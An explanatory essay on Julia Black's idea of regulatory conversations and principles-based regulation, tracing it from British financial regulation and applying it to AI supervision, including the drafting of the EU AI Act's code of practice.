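# Julia Black's "Regulatory Conversations" and the Supervision of AI

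## What Black meant by regulatory conversations

Regulatory conversations are the exchanges through which those involved in a field of regulation give its rules meaning. They include meetings, letters, consultation papers, guidance, speeches and arguments over particular cases. In *Regulatory Conversations*, an article in the *Journal of Law and Society*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2002) proposed studying these exchanges in their own right. She argued that they help to constitute regulation and are more than commentary on rules whose meaning is already settled. To study them, she drew on discourse analysis, which examines how language use shapes meaning, identity, knowledge and power.

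Black developed the idea while studying British finance. It is relevant to AI because recent technology laws also use open-ended terms. The European Union's AI Act and its Digital Markets Act, which covers large online platforms, both leave much for officials and companies to work out between them.

### Where the idea came from

In the mid-1980s the British government deregulated the City of London while building a new system to police it. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Regulators as Rule Makers*, Black (1993) traced how the rules were made under the Financial Services Act 1986. Parliament gave the regulatory powers to a government minister, who could pass them to the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company. The self-regulating organisations under SIB, of which there were four by 1993, wrote and enforced rules for their own members. One covered securities and futures dealers,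 for example, and another covered fund managers.

It was unclear whether SIB or the self-regulating organisations had final authority over the rules. At first SIB's rules bound only the few firms it regulated itself. The self-regulating organisations wrote their own rules, which had to protect investors to an equivalent level. Once SIB had recognised an organisation, it could not order it to change a rule. It could only withdraw recognition, a drastic step. After long battles, Parliament amended the Act in 1989 to let SIB issue principles binding on every authorised firm, and SIB issued ten. According to Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, SIB's main motive was to settle its standing against the self-regulating organisations. Anyone who had watched this closely would find it hard to think of a rule as a finished text that the state hands down to a firm.

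A rule here is a general standard that tells people what they must, may or must not do. Black's thesis analysed rules along four dimensions (substance, status, character and structure) and treated the choice among types of rule as a decision in itself. A principle is a broad rule that states a purpose and uses words of judgement such as "fair" or "suitable". A narrower rule might say "within 2 business days", an example from *Principles based regulation*, her Sydney talk (Black, 2007). The choice mattered under the 1986 Act because a firm that broke one of SIB's principles faced discipline from its self-regulating organisation, while a firm that broke one of the rules SIB had designated could face a claim for damages from private investors who had lost money.

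Two further works led up to the 2002 article. In the book *Rules and Regulators* (1997), Black described interpretive communities, which are groups whose members read a rule in the same way because they share assumptions and practice. Members of such a community may have little trouble with a broad rule that a newcomer finds very difficult. Georgosouli (2008) drew on Black's account in *The nature of the FSA policy of rule use*, which examined the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the single regulator that replaced the arrangements of 1986. The second work was a 1998 article, "Talking about Regulation". Black later cited it for the point that regulators and firms produce regulation together and elaborate the meaning of its rules as they keep talking.

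### Who takes part

Black's 2002 definition of regulatory conversations covers communication between "all involved in the regulatory 'space'", not just talks between a regulator and a firm. Her later wording encourages the narrower reading. In 2008 she described the meaning of rules as emerging from repeated communications "between regulator and regulated", with trade associations and others as third parties.

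Leigh Hancher and Michael Moran introduced that spatial metaphor to the study of regulation in 1989, and Scott (2001) developed it in *Analysing Regulatory Space*. Regulatory space means all the public and private bodies that influence how an activity is regulated, together with the resources each of them holds. Legal authority is one resource. Scott adds information, wealth and organisational capacity, and points out that a firm with plenty of these three has considerable informal authority regardless of the statute. One of his cases is New Zealand, which opened its telecommunications market without creating a regulator. An official inquiry later concluded that the privatised company, Telecom New Zealand, had in effect become the regulator.

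Regulatory conversations therefore include more than supervision, the continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand information and have discretion over how to respond. A trade association that tells its members how to read a rule is also taking part, and so is a consumer group that disputes that reading. Some of these conversations involve no firms. In *Encouraging regulatory conversations*, a 2015 magazine piece from carr, a research centre at the London School of Economics, Black and Martin Lodge used the phrase for meetings where safety and quality regulators compared experiences with one another and with academics.

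Scott found the notion of managing regulation through conversations, as it stood in 2001, suggestive but thought it still seemed to assume a hierarchy. Black's wording a year later partly meets his objection, because "all involved" doesn't place any participant above another. Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, also called regulation a two-way process, "or three or four-way", though she added that the exchange between regulator and firm matters particularly when rules are put into practice. Bilateral talks therefore deserve the attention they get, but they are only part of the regulatory conversation.

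### Five contentions and an invented dispute

Black took five contentions from discourse analysis and asked how each might help explain regulation. An invented case helps to tell them apart, though the case and its analysis are this report's own, not Black's. Suppose a statute requires AI companies to carry out "adequate testing" before they release a model. One company tested its new model with 5,000 automated prompts that ask for dangerous help, and the model refused 99 per cent of them. The company thinks it has met the requirement, but the official who supervises it disagrees.

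**Meaning and coordination.** Words mean different things in different contexts and genres, and people who develop shared ways of using them can coordinate what they do. The company's engineers come from a field where testing a model means running it against a fixed set of questions and reporting the score. The official used to work on medical devices, where testing means trying to make the device fail under real conditions of use. Both have read the same sentence and think its meaning is plain. After some months of letters and meetings, they agree, without any change to the statute, that testing is adequate if outside experts have also spent two weeks trying to get round the model's refusals. The company can now plan its release dates, and a second company can guess what it will face.

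Better drafting can sometimes avoid these problems, but a definition adds words that may also need interpreting. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bars vehicles from a park. Georgosouli (2023), in *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK*, supposes that someone defines "vehicle" in Hart's rule as a passenger car. That definition still leaves open what to do about a truck, a wheelchair or a pram.

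**Identity.** Black also argues that communication produces identities, and that these affect how people act. If an official addresses a company as a responsible developer and invites it to share early results, its staff may come to see themselves that way and volunteer the tests that went badly. If the official writes as an inspector to a suspect, every reply will come from a lawyer. Whether the regulator sees those test results therefore depends on how each side views the other. Black later found an identity of this kind in the rhetoric of principles-based regulation (regulation that relies on broad standards and leaves firms to work out how to meet them), which portrays the firm as an organisation that observes and corrects itself. Firms have obvious reasons to like this description, and an official has to find out by other means whether it fits a given firm.

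Black's third contention is that language frames thought, and produces and reproduces knowledge. Two parties who trust each other and agree on their terms can therefore still overlook the same thing. Once the company and the official talk about adequacy as a rate of refusals, the company collects refusal rates, the official compares them with last year's, and researchers publish better ways to measure them. Suppose the model also harms people slowly, by flattering them over months of use. No single prompt shows this harm, so refusal rates don't measure it and it doesn't appear in the file.

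Economists have long pointed out that a firm knows more about its business than its regulator does. In *Critical Reflections*, Black described a more radical view, common to several schools of theory, that no single party has all the knowledge needed and each builds its picture of the world through its own frame. If that is right, a regulator who obtained every document a firm held would still have only the firm's picture, organized by the firm's categories.

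**Power.** The fourth contention, which Black calls closely related to the third, is that language carries the values of social groups and can establish one perspective as orthodox. In the invented case, the refusal rate came from the laboratories. They built the test sets, employ most of the people who understand them, and can send twelve specialists to a meeting where the regulator has two. A charity that works with people harmed by chatbots has a different idea of adequate testing but nobody who can turn it into a benchmark. The company can get its way without threatening or deceiving anyone because the discussion already uses its terms.

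Some of this power lies outside language. The official may be able to block the release, and the company may be able to hire the official. Information and organisation, which are on Scott's list of resources, also give a party influence over what counts as compliance, even when others have not adopted its vocabulary. SIB's ten principles combined linguistic power with legal power. They were broad statements that every firm had to follow, and they let SIB address the whole industry in its own words, but SIB could issue them only because Parliament had changed the law.

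**Contestability.** Black's last contention is that meaning, thought, knowledge and power are all "contestable, contested and dynamic". This qualifies the fourth contention, because it means that even the strongest party cannot fix the meaning of "adequate" for good. A year after release, a newspaper might report on users ruined by the model's flattery. If a rival company then says that it always tested for this, and a court asks why the official did not, the old usage, which had looked like common sense, starts to look like a favour to the industry. Parliament altered the arrangements of 1986 after only three years. During the financial crisis, Black noted that political support can swing from broad principles towards detailed prescription when things go wrong.

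Similar contests arise over who may interpret a rule. Whoever wrote the rule does not automatically have interpretive authority, the accepted standing to say what it means in a given case. *‘Says who?’* (Black, 2017) examines three bodies that issue standards across borders, one for accounting, one for industrial products and processes, and one for forestry, and asks how far each tries to keep control over how others interpret its norms.

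### Whether more talk is better

The five contentions support the claim that regulation works through talk, but they do not establish that more talk makes it work better. They apply just as well to a bad regime as to a good one, since officials who had sided entirely with the industry might still talk to it every day.

That outcome is usually called regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public purpose. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, observes that people use the term freely for any dysfunctional agency, while social scientists have had trouble identifying how capture arises and persists. She offers a cultural account, based on fieldwork on the digital provisions of trade agreements. The "third face" in her title is political theory's term for power that shapes what people believe and want.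 Capture of that kind would fit Black's third and fourth contentions closely. The official in the invented case takes no bribe and expects no job, and sincerely believes that the refusal rate is what matters.

Black was wary of presenting conversation as a cure. Her 2002 article describes these exchanges as important sites of conflict, and in 2008 she complained that the rhetoric of principles-based regulation evokes a Utopia of trust in which contests of power drop out of view. In the Sydney talk she said regulators and scholars needed to look much more closely at the "rules of engagement" for regulatory conversations. The piece she wrote with Lodge comes nearest to advocacy. They wanted regulators to talk to one another more, and ran a forum for this from June 2014, but they expected the meetings to become polished presentations of "best practice" without trust and curiosity. The forum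 met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That seems sensible for regulators who want to discuss their failures. It would be more troubling between a regulator and a company, because the frankness would disadvantage everyone outside the room.

British financial regulators have experimented with turning parts of their rulebooks into code that machines can read and carry out, partly so that reporting rules depend less on human interpretation. In her 2023 article, Georgosouli compared the imagined result to a traffic light, which signals stop or go and leaves nothing to discuss. She doubted that it would work, because even the most technical reporting rule has to be read together with vaguer ones. Part of her case rested on the limits of machines that needed highly structured data, and language models have weakened that part. But she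 also argued that interpretation by people is participatory and deliberative, and that a regulator's legitimacy would suffer without it even if the machines were good enough. This argument supports keeping some conversation, though how much and with whom remains open.

### Georgosouli's objection

Georgosouli had earlier questioned whether conversation is even the right model for interpreting a rule. In her doctoral thesis, *Regulatory interpretation*, she traced what she called the communicative thesis to Black's study of rules under the 1986 Act. On this view, interpretation is a kind of communication that is bound to fail, and regulators keep explaining themselves to prevent or repair the failures. In her article *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010), she renamed it the conversational thesis and identified several contemporary writings on rules that supported it. She was therefore criticising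 a family of views that includes Black's early work, rather than the 2002 article specifically.

Black's argument starts from the conversational thesis, which holds that people interpret a regulation much as they interpret one another in conversation, by trying to understand what the speaker means. If interpretation involved nothing more, the meaning of a provision would depend on what the people interpreting it happen to believe or prefer. But those people have interests: a company gains if "adequate" comes to mean "cheap", and an official may gain from a year without trouble. With nothing outside the conversation to check them, interpretation becomes a cynical game of capture and rent-seeking, which is the pursuit of gains from the rules themselves instead of from anything one produces. So an interpretation must be checked against something other than the parties' agreement.

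Georgosouli's alternative is that interpretation must be judged by the public standards that best justify the regulatory practice in question. She called this the constructive thesis and took it from Ronald Dworkin, who held that lawyers should read the law in the light that best justifies it as a whole. She also thought that interpretation should not waste scarce public resources, and that the constructive thesis could satisfy both demands.

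Suppose that in the invented case the company and the official agree that refusal rates are enough. If the duty means simply what the parties to the conversation have come to understand by it, their agreement settles the question. On the constructive thesis, their agreement is at most evidence, and the company still has to show that a high refusal rate serves the law's purpose in requiring testing.

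Black's contention about power already concedes the most worrying step in this criticism, that interested parties will bend meanings their way and that the stronger ones will often succeed. She describes the danger and Georgosouli wants a standard for condemning it, so up to this point their views are compatible. But an observer could not use the five contentions to tell whether the meaning of "adequate" changed because the official learned something or because the official gave in, since both would look like a shared linguistic practice taking shape. Georgosouli seems right that this judgement requires a view of what the rule is for.

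Contestability gives Black a partial reply. If a captured meaning can always be reopened, the collapse that Georgosouli fears need not be permanent. Georgosouli's public standards are contestable too, because people disagree about what justifies a regulatory regime, and somebody has to decide. She made a version of this point herself in 2008. She answered the suggestion that the FSA's statutory objectives would keep it in check by saying that the objectives needed interpreting and that the FSA was the final judge of what they meant. A Dworkinian would reply that some answers are still better than others, and that arguing about purposes is better than bargaining over preferences. That is a fair reply, but the arguing will still take place in a regulatory conversation, among whoever takes part in it.

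In *Regulation and the Common Good* (Craven, Prosser and Black, 2024), a published exchange that followed a workshop, Black said she was interested in what sources of knowledge legislators and regulators draw on, "and thus who is admitted, and who excluded" from the wider conversation about goals, principles and norms. She added that more powerful actors often crowd out consumers, citizens and smaller businesses, and that it takes political courage to impose costs on a vocal industry when the benefits are diffuse and distant. Similar complaints about access followed the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models.

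This qualifies an argument that Scott and Black both made some twenty years earlier. Scott reasoned that dispersed authority makes capture difficult, because it is hard even to identify whom to capture. In *Critical Reflections*, Black likewise countered theories of capture with the view that no single actor can dominate regulation. This reasoning holds when different actors hold the various resources, but it is much weaker when one company has the information, the money and the specialists, and the people who would object are missing. The charity in the invented case can contest the meaning of "adequate testing" only if it learns that the company and the official have settled on one.

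## How conversation gives broad principles a definite meaning

Black argued in 2008 that making a rule more exact helps a firm know where it stands only up to a point. Past that point, each new definition or exception opens gaps and may clash with another provision, so the rule gets harder to apply. This limits what a firm that has to carry out "adequate testing" can gain from the more exact rule that it and its lawyers will usually want. In Black's account, a rule is certain when the people who use it understand it in the same way, including the regulator's staff, the firm's staff and any tribunal or court that may have to decide a dispute. A firm and its supervisor can therefore agree about a rule and still lack certainty, because a tribunal may read it differently.

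Black illustrated the trade-offs with three ways of telling a securities firm to carry out its customers' orders on time. The table sets them beside three versions of one AI requirement, invented for this report.

| Type of rule | Black's example, in brief | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. | Before release, a model must refuse at least 99 per cent of 5,000 prompts that ask for dangerous help. |
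| Principle | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. | Before release, a company must test a model adequately, with due regard to the people it could harm. |
| Detailed rule | Execute orders within one business day in listed circumstances, with definitions of "customer" and "order" and exceptions for orders that need longer. | Before releasing a new model, other than a minor update, a company must run listed tests for each listed hazard and give outside experts ten working days with the model. Definitions of "new model", "minor update" and "outside expert" follow. |

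Anyone can apply the bright-line rule, but following it may not serve its purpose. Some customers would do better if the firm took longer over their orders, and a firm could avoid the rule by combining small orders into large ones. A company could pass the AI version by choosing easy prompts.

The detailed rule comes closer to the purpose if its drafters chose the right conditions, though every list leaves something out. In the AI version, people would argue instead about what counts as a "minor update", because a company could change its model slightly every week and technically never release a new one.

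A principle is harder to evade than a detailed rule because its purpose is explicit. But a firm may have to weigh as many factors as it would under the detailed rule, even though the principle looks simple, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether its application is certain. Black therefore recommended combining the types of rule, with detailed rules supporting the principles in particular areas.

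### Principles on paper and in practice

People who argue about principles-based regulation often mean different things by it. In the formal version, the rulebook contains broad principles that express everyone's fundamental obligations. In the substantive version, officials and firms behave in the ways people associate with principles, whatever the rulebook looks like. Black called the combination "full" principles-based regulation. She called it polycentric when other bodies, such as trade associations and consultants, also help work out what the principles mean. The EU's code of practice for AI models would count as polycentric under this definition.

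A regulator's practice can differ from the text of the law. British Columbia's legislature passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, but the province's securities commission still changed how it monitored firms and enforced the old law. Officials can also apply a principle so rigidly that firms return to ticking boxes. In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2010) rearranged the scheme to separate text from practice. She asked whether a regime was principles-based in form or in substance, and then whether it operated in a "dyadic" setting, between a regulator and a firm, or in a polycentric one.

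Regulatory conversations, which Black described as repeated and reasoned exchanges, are one mark of substantive regulation. The others are enforcement that responds to a firm's attitude, attention to outcomes, more responsibility for firms to work out what to do, and scrutiny of firms' own management systems. A regime may have only some of these.

Black's main example was the FSA's Treating Customers Fairly initiative. Firms proposed using customer satisfaction surveys to show that they had sold suitable products. The FSA replied that financial products are opaque, so a customer may be satisfied with an unsuitable one. (An AI company that cited high user ratings for a flattering model could expect the same reply.) The FSA also set firms six outcomes to achieve and published examples of good and poor practice. Firms had to use mystery shoppers to check on their own sales staff. They also had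 to show that they considered customers' interests at every stage, from the design of a product to after its sale. In her Sydney talk, Black pointed out that the FSA had done all this without introducing any new rules.

The word "reasoned" matters because, as Black added in 2010, the parties cannot settle on just any interpretation they like. The principle's goal always limits what they may agree. This partly answers Georgosouli's objection that interested parties will bend meanings to suit themselves. But Black expected a "battle for interpretive control" over who would say what the goal requires. She also noted that consultants and advisers often play a key part in these conversations, while consumers rarely do.

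### Citigroup and the shield

In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup for a trading strategy that broke no specific rule. Five traders in its London office had built a programme that placed sell orders on several European bond markets at once. They sold EUR 12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought back EUR 3.8 billion at lower prices. The programme sent orders for more bonds than existed. At least one market closed, and the disruption lasted several days. The FSA relied only on two principles, which required firms to conduct their business with due care and diligence and to organise it responsibly with adequate risk management. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it surrender £9.96 million of profit.

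For Black, the case showed how principles can cover conduct that regulators failed to foresee. No rule prohibited the strategy because nobody in the market had imagined it. Nobody had discussed it either, so other firms learned what "due care" required from the fine, which was a harsh way for the regulator to communicate it. Firms had some protection, because the FSA had to show that a firm was at fault and private parties could not sue over a breach of a principle.

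Firms had reason to be surprised by the FSA's approach. In 1999 its chairman told an industry body to expect few cases based on a principle alone, but in 2006 the FSA publicly withdrew that reassurance. According to Black, the share of enforcement actions based solely on principles rose from 30 per cent in 2006/07 to 44 per cent in 2007/08.

Guidance was a gentler way to settle what a principle meant. Trade associations could write guidance on how to meet a principle and ask the FSA to confirm it. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, although the guidance was not formally a safe harbour. The FSA promised not to use the guidance as a "sword" against firms that chose another method. For money laundering, the FSA cut its own rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry steering group. Black thought this was worthwhile but easy,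 since the old rules had mostly repeated the group's guidance or the legislation.

The arrangement let an industry publish its understanding of a principle while leaving the principle open to other interpretations. It also let the industry draft the first interpretation. A cautious firm has little reason to try a better method if an approved one comes with protection.

### How principles can defeat themselves

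That last difficulty is an example of Black's "compliance paradox", which builds on work by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz. Principles let firms choose their methods, but a firm that doesn't know what the regulator will accept tends to be cautious. Consultants also make firms' methods more alike by selling similar systems to one firm after another. Black had heard anecdotes of an "arms race" among financial institutions to buy the latest systems for treating customers fairly, though she acknowledged that no detailed research yet existed on the initiative's effects inside firms.

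The interpretive paradox is that a general principle can acquire a very specific meaning. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not specify how many shares a company had to make available, but the Exchange used a rule of thumb that at least 10 per cent should go to the public. This did little harm, because every AIM company had to retain a professional adviser, and the advisers knew about the rule of thumb. Regulators' staff develop such habits to save thought or keep their decisions consistent. When outsiders don't know about them, firms face a constraint as rigid as a detailed rule but can't read it.

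Explaining a principle can also make it harder to understand, which is the communicative paradox. When too much conversation has caused the confusion, more will not clear it up. The FSA elaborated on fair treatment in many speeches and policy documents, and compliance staff searched each speech for signs of a change. Lawyers had the further problem that they were trained to read legal texts using settled canons, while officials reasoned from purposes and consequences and did not necessarily feel bound by their earlier decisions.

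Black's enforcement paradox concerns penalties for misreading a principle. A firm that interprets a principle faces what she called interpretive risk, the risk that the final arbiter will disagree with its reading. If the regulator punishes every mistake, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will not survive. But a regulator that never punishes anyone will struggle to persuade a reluctant firm. To enforce a duty to provide "a safe system of work", an inspector needs the firm to accept her authority to interpret it, because she cannot simply point to the text as she could with a rule on the size of fire doors. Black suggested that regulators could issue guidance to make mistaken readings less likely, and allow a defence for firms that had taken due care.

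Trust can ease most of these problems, but it too involves a paradox. Principles can help a regulator and its firms trust one another, yet they hardly work unless a good deal of trust already exists. Black considered this the ultimate paradox. She also named an internal management paradox, in which principles give a firm's compliance staff a larger role and may overload them, and an ethical paradox, in which asking a firm to use its judgement may lead it to calculate whether it can get away with a breach.

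### What the financial crisis showed

Much of that trust disappeared in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. The FSA was supposed to monitor Northern Rock, a British bank that nearly failed, on a "close and continuous" basis, but its monitoring was remote and occasional. Adair Turner, the FSA's incoming chairman, told a parliamentary committee that politicians had pressed it to regulate more lightly and had not asked whether it was examining banks' business models closely enough. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, concluded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black wrote in 2010 that the loss of trust had dealt the substantive version "a potentially fatal blow".

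The legal scholar Cristie Ford, in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, also published in 2010, blamed weak regulators more than broad drafting. She noted that the United States, whose system is usually described as rules-based, had fared no better than Britain. One of her examples was a voluntary programme in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission let five large investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The division in charge had seven staff for the programme, and they completed no inspections in the eighteen months before one of the banks, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008.

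Ford argued that principles need a working interpretive community, with the regulator as an independent and sceptical member. Otherwise, firms will define the terms in their own interest, and their meaning will gradually shift towards more risk and less protection. She wanted regulators to have enough staff, direct access to information, the ability to test firms' models, and the confidence to doubt what firms say. She also worried that regulators and bankers thought too much alike, and wanted wider participation.

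This defence is a little too convenient, because supporters of principles can attribute any failure to poor supervision. Still, the FSA's own record offers some evidence for it. Black observed that, before the crisis, the FSA supervised the sale of financial products to the public very closely, based on the single principle of fair treatment, while it deferred to senior managers at the big banks. She attributed the difference partly to politics, because consumers are constituents and international banking business can move abroad. She suggested that if fair treatment was an example of what the FSA meant by principles-based regulation, then arguably the FSA had not been principles-based enough.

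The comparison shows that broad principles are compatible with intrusive supervision. It doesn't show that the supervision worked, and in 2008 Black thought it was too early to know whether the initiative would reduce the sale of unsuitable products. Ford accepted that some matters may need bright-line rules. Her example was bank capital, where Canada's limits were comparatively strict and observers often credited them with helping its banks through the crisis.

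### Starting with principles for AI

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a similar mixture for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They advise governments to begin mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and to move towards rules as good practice emerges. A few duties could be specific from the start, such as reporting certain categories of information. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers comply. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

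The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and its authors say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if any of them is contested. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices even though their incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that developers are large and rich enough to bear the legal uncertainty, and that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

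These last assumptions are the most open to doubt. Schuett and colleagues cite Black's 2008 paper in describing principles-based regulation, and testing their plan against her paradoxes and Ford's history is a further step. Assessing a safety practice is probably easier than inventing one, but the seven American officials only had to assess the banks' models and still could not keep up. A regulator's ignorance is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it also leaves companies to decide what the principles mean.

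Schuett and colleagues warn of regulatory capture and call for governments to build up expertise urgently. If the first safety cases arrive before the regulator has people who can judge them, the early approvals will shape what everyone understands by "acceptable", and a better-staffed regulator will later have to argue against its own past decisions. Officials who work in a developer's office should learn much more about its systems, but they may also come to share the developer's view of them.

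The interpretive paradox suggests that the planned move towards rules will begin whether or not anyone announces it. Suppose three companies in a row each do two weeks of testing with outside experts, and the supervisor accepts this each time. The fourth company will in effect face a two-week rule, and it needs to know that. The supervisor could tell it through confirmed guidance of the British kind, which would leave room for better methods. The compliance paradox then becomes a serious worry. One of the main reasons for starting with principles is to encourage developers to invent better safety practices, but the protection that confirmed guidance offers gives them a reason to copy the first practice officials approved.

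In 2026, the US government and the leading AI companies have been holding talks with few published norms. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

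This comes closest to the enforcement paradox, except that there are no principles. Black thought that a regulator with no principle to invoke would be largely powerless against a firm that had broken no detailed rule. The American officials got their power from export controls instead. A company in that position bears interpretive risk but has no text to consult, so it has good reason to do whatever officials seem to want, or to ask for rules. The companies in the talks may come to understand quite well what the government expects of them, but smaller developers, and anyone who suspects that the government is asking for too little, have no published guidance from which to learn it.

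## Codes of practice under the EU AI Act

The European Union, unlike the United States, has given AI companies a text to consult. Its AI Act imposes broad duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and lets providers show that they comply by following a code of practice. The European Commission published the first such code in July 2025, after more than nine months of meetings and drafts. That process was a regulatory conversation on an unusually large scale. Black's work on interpretation predates the code, so applying her ideas to it extends them to a case she did not study.

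### What the Act leaves open

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists the duties of every provider. A provider must document how it trained and tested its model, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Most open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Every provider must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds duties for the most capable models, which carry systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their providers must evaluate them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. The invented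 duty of "adequate testing" is close to this wording.

The code is more detailed than the Act. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, the final version contains 40 measures, five of them on copyright. The Act requires a provider's copyright policy to respect rights holders' refusals to let others mine their works for data. The code has a five-point measure on how a company should find and obey those refusals when its software crawls the web.

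Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act during the final talks, which took place behind closed doors. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed such codes in its own version of the law. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed imposing "un-tested norms" on these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Adding the codes gave companies a role in interpreting their duties before those duties were fully written.

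The code has a modest legal effect. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the Act. Following the code only helps a company demonstrate compliance, and only until such a standard exists. A company that doesn't sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

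Signing the code has a larger practical effect. In its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. It adds that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will treat signatories who need time to carry out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies that don't sign have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code in a "gap analysis". They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

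The code therefore protects companies that follow it, much like the industry guidance that the FSA confirmed in Britain. But the gap analysis brings the code closer to being used against companies that reject it than the FSA promised for its confirmed guidance, because those companies may still have to justify themselves in the code's terms.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office ran the process. The European Commission's call for participants invited model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, rights holders, academics and other experts to apply. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and a separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three others covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce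 them, and companies' internal governance.

Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office chose and did not pay, chaired these groups and wrote the text. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. Unlike the committees that write European technical standards, the chairs did not have to seek consensus, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed.

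| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

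The fast schedule strained everyone involved. The first two drafts were five weeks apart, and in that time the chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission. Working group members could also give spoken comments, question the chairs and answer interactive polls. The chairs consulted members of the European Parliament in every round, but national regulators contributed nothing because none was operating yet. Despite the fast schedule, the code missed its legal deadline of 2 May by more than two months.

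Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops during each round, as the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced. These workshops followed the Chatham House rule, and the other participants received high-level minutes.

The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had signed by then, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code restricted innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

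In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI was still listed as having signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not listed.

The code had 26 signatures and a favourable assessment only three weeks after the final text appeared. That would have been difficult unless the chairs already knew roughly what the companies and the Commission would accept. A voluntary code that no large developer signs is of little use, so each large developer had a kind of veto that a charity or an authors' society did not. The developers would have had this bargaining power even if everyone had attended the same meetings.

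### What happened to the performance indicators

Under *Article 56* of the Act, the AI Office must aim for codes that set out commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate", and for regular reports on how participants carry them out. An indicator might be the number of days a company takes to report a serious incident. The second draft of the general-purpose AI code included indicators of this kind. The chairs dropped them in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and sharpened the commitments on reporting instead.

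Companies had an obvious reason to welcome the change, since they can choose how to describe their work, whereas missing a numerical target is plainly a failure. Numbers would also be easier than long reports for outside groups to compare, if those groups could obtain either.

There were also respectable reasons for the change. Indicators can narrow what officials look for, as refusal rates did in the invented case. Fixed indicators can also become outdated when models change every few months. Article 56 also requires indicators to reflect differences in participants' size and capacity, which makes it awkward to set one number for both Google and a small start-up.

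Outsiders cannot easily establish which of these reasons persuaded the chairs. The Chatham House rule prevents anyone who attended a provider workshop from saying which company argued for what. A critic who suspects pressure and a chair who denies it therefore both have little evidence to cite.

The Act asks for indicators only "as appropriate", so a code without them can still be lawful. That matters less than whether the reports that replaced the indicators allow the AI Office to discover that a company's safety measures are failing.

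### Is there evidence of capture?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the drafting process gave the big model providers privileged access. The basic facts support the complaint, since providers could discuss the text directly with its drafters, while most other participants sent comments or attended large online meetings where few got to speak.

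The Commission had already explained that providers had separate workshops because they are the code's main addressees. The Act also gives providers a different role from other groups, since the AI Office may invite them "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Providers also know most about how their models work. The chairs could meet other groups on request, and the Commission said in March 2025 that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream providers to further discussions.

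These are good reasons for talking to the companies, but weaker ones for talking to them separately, because the people whom a model might harm, or whose books it was trained on, also know things that the companies don't. But an official can listen mostly to companies and still decide against them, so unequal access shows only that the companies had a better chance to persuade. Capture requires regulation to move towards the industry's interests and away from the public purpose.

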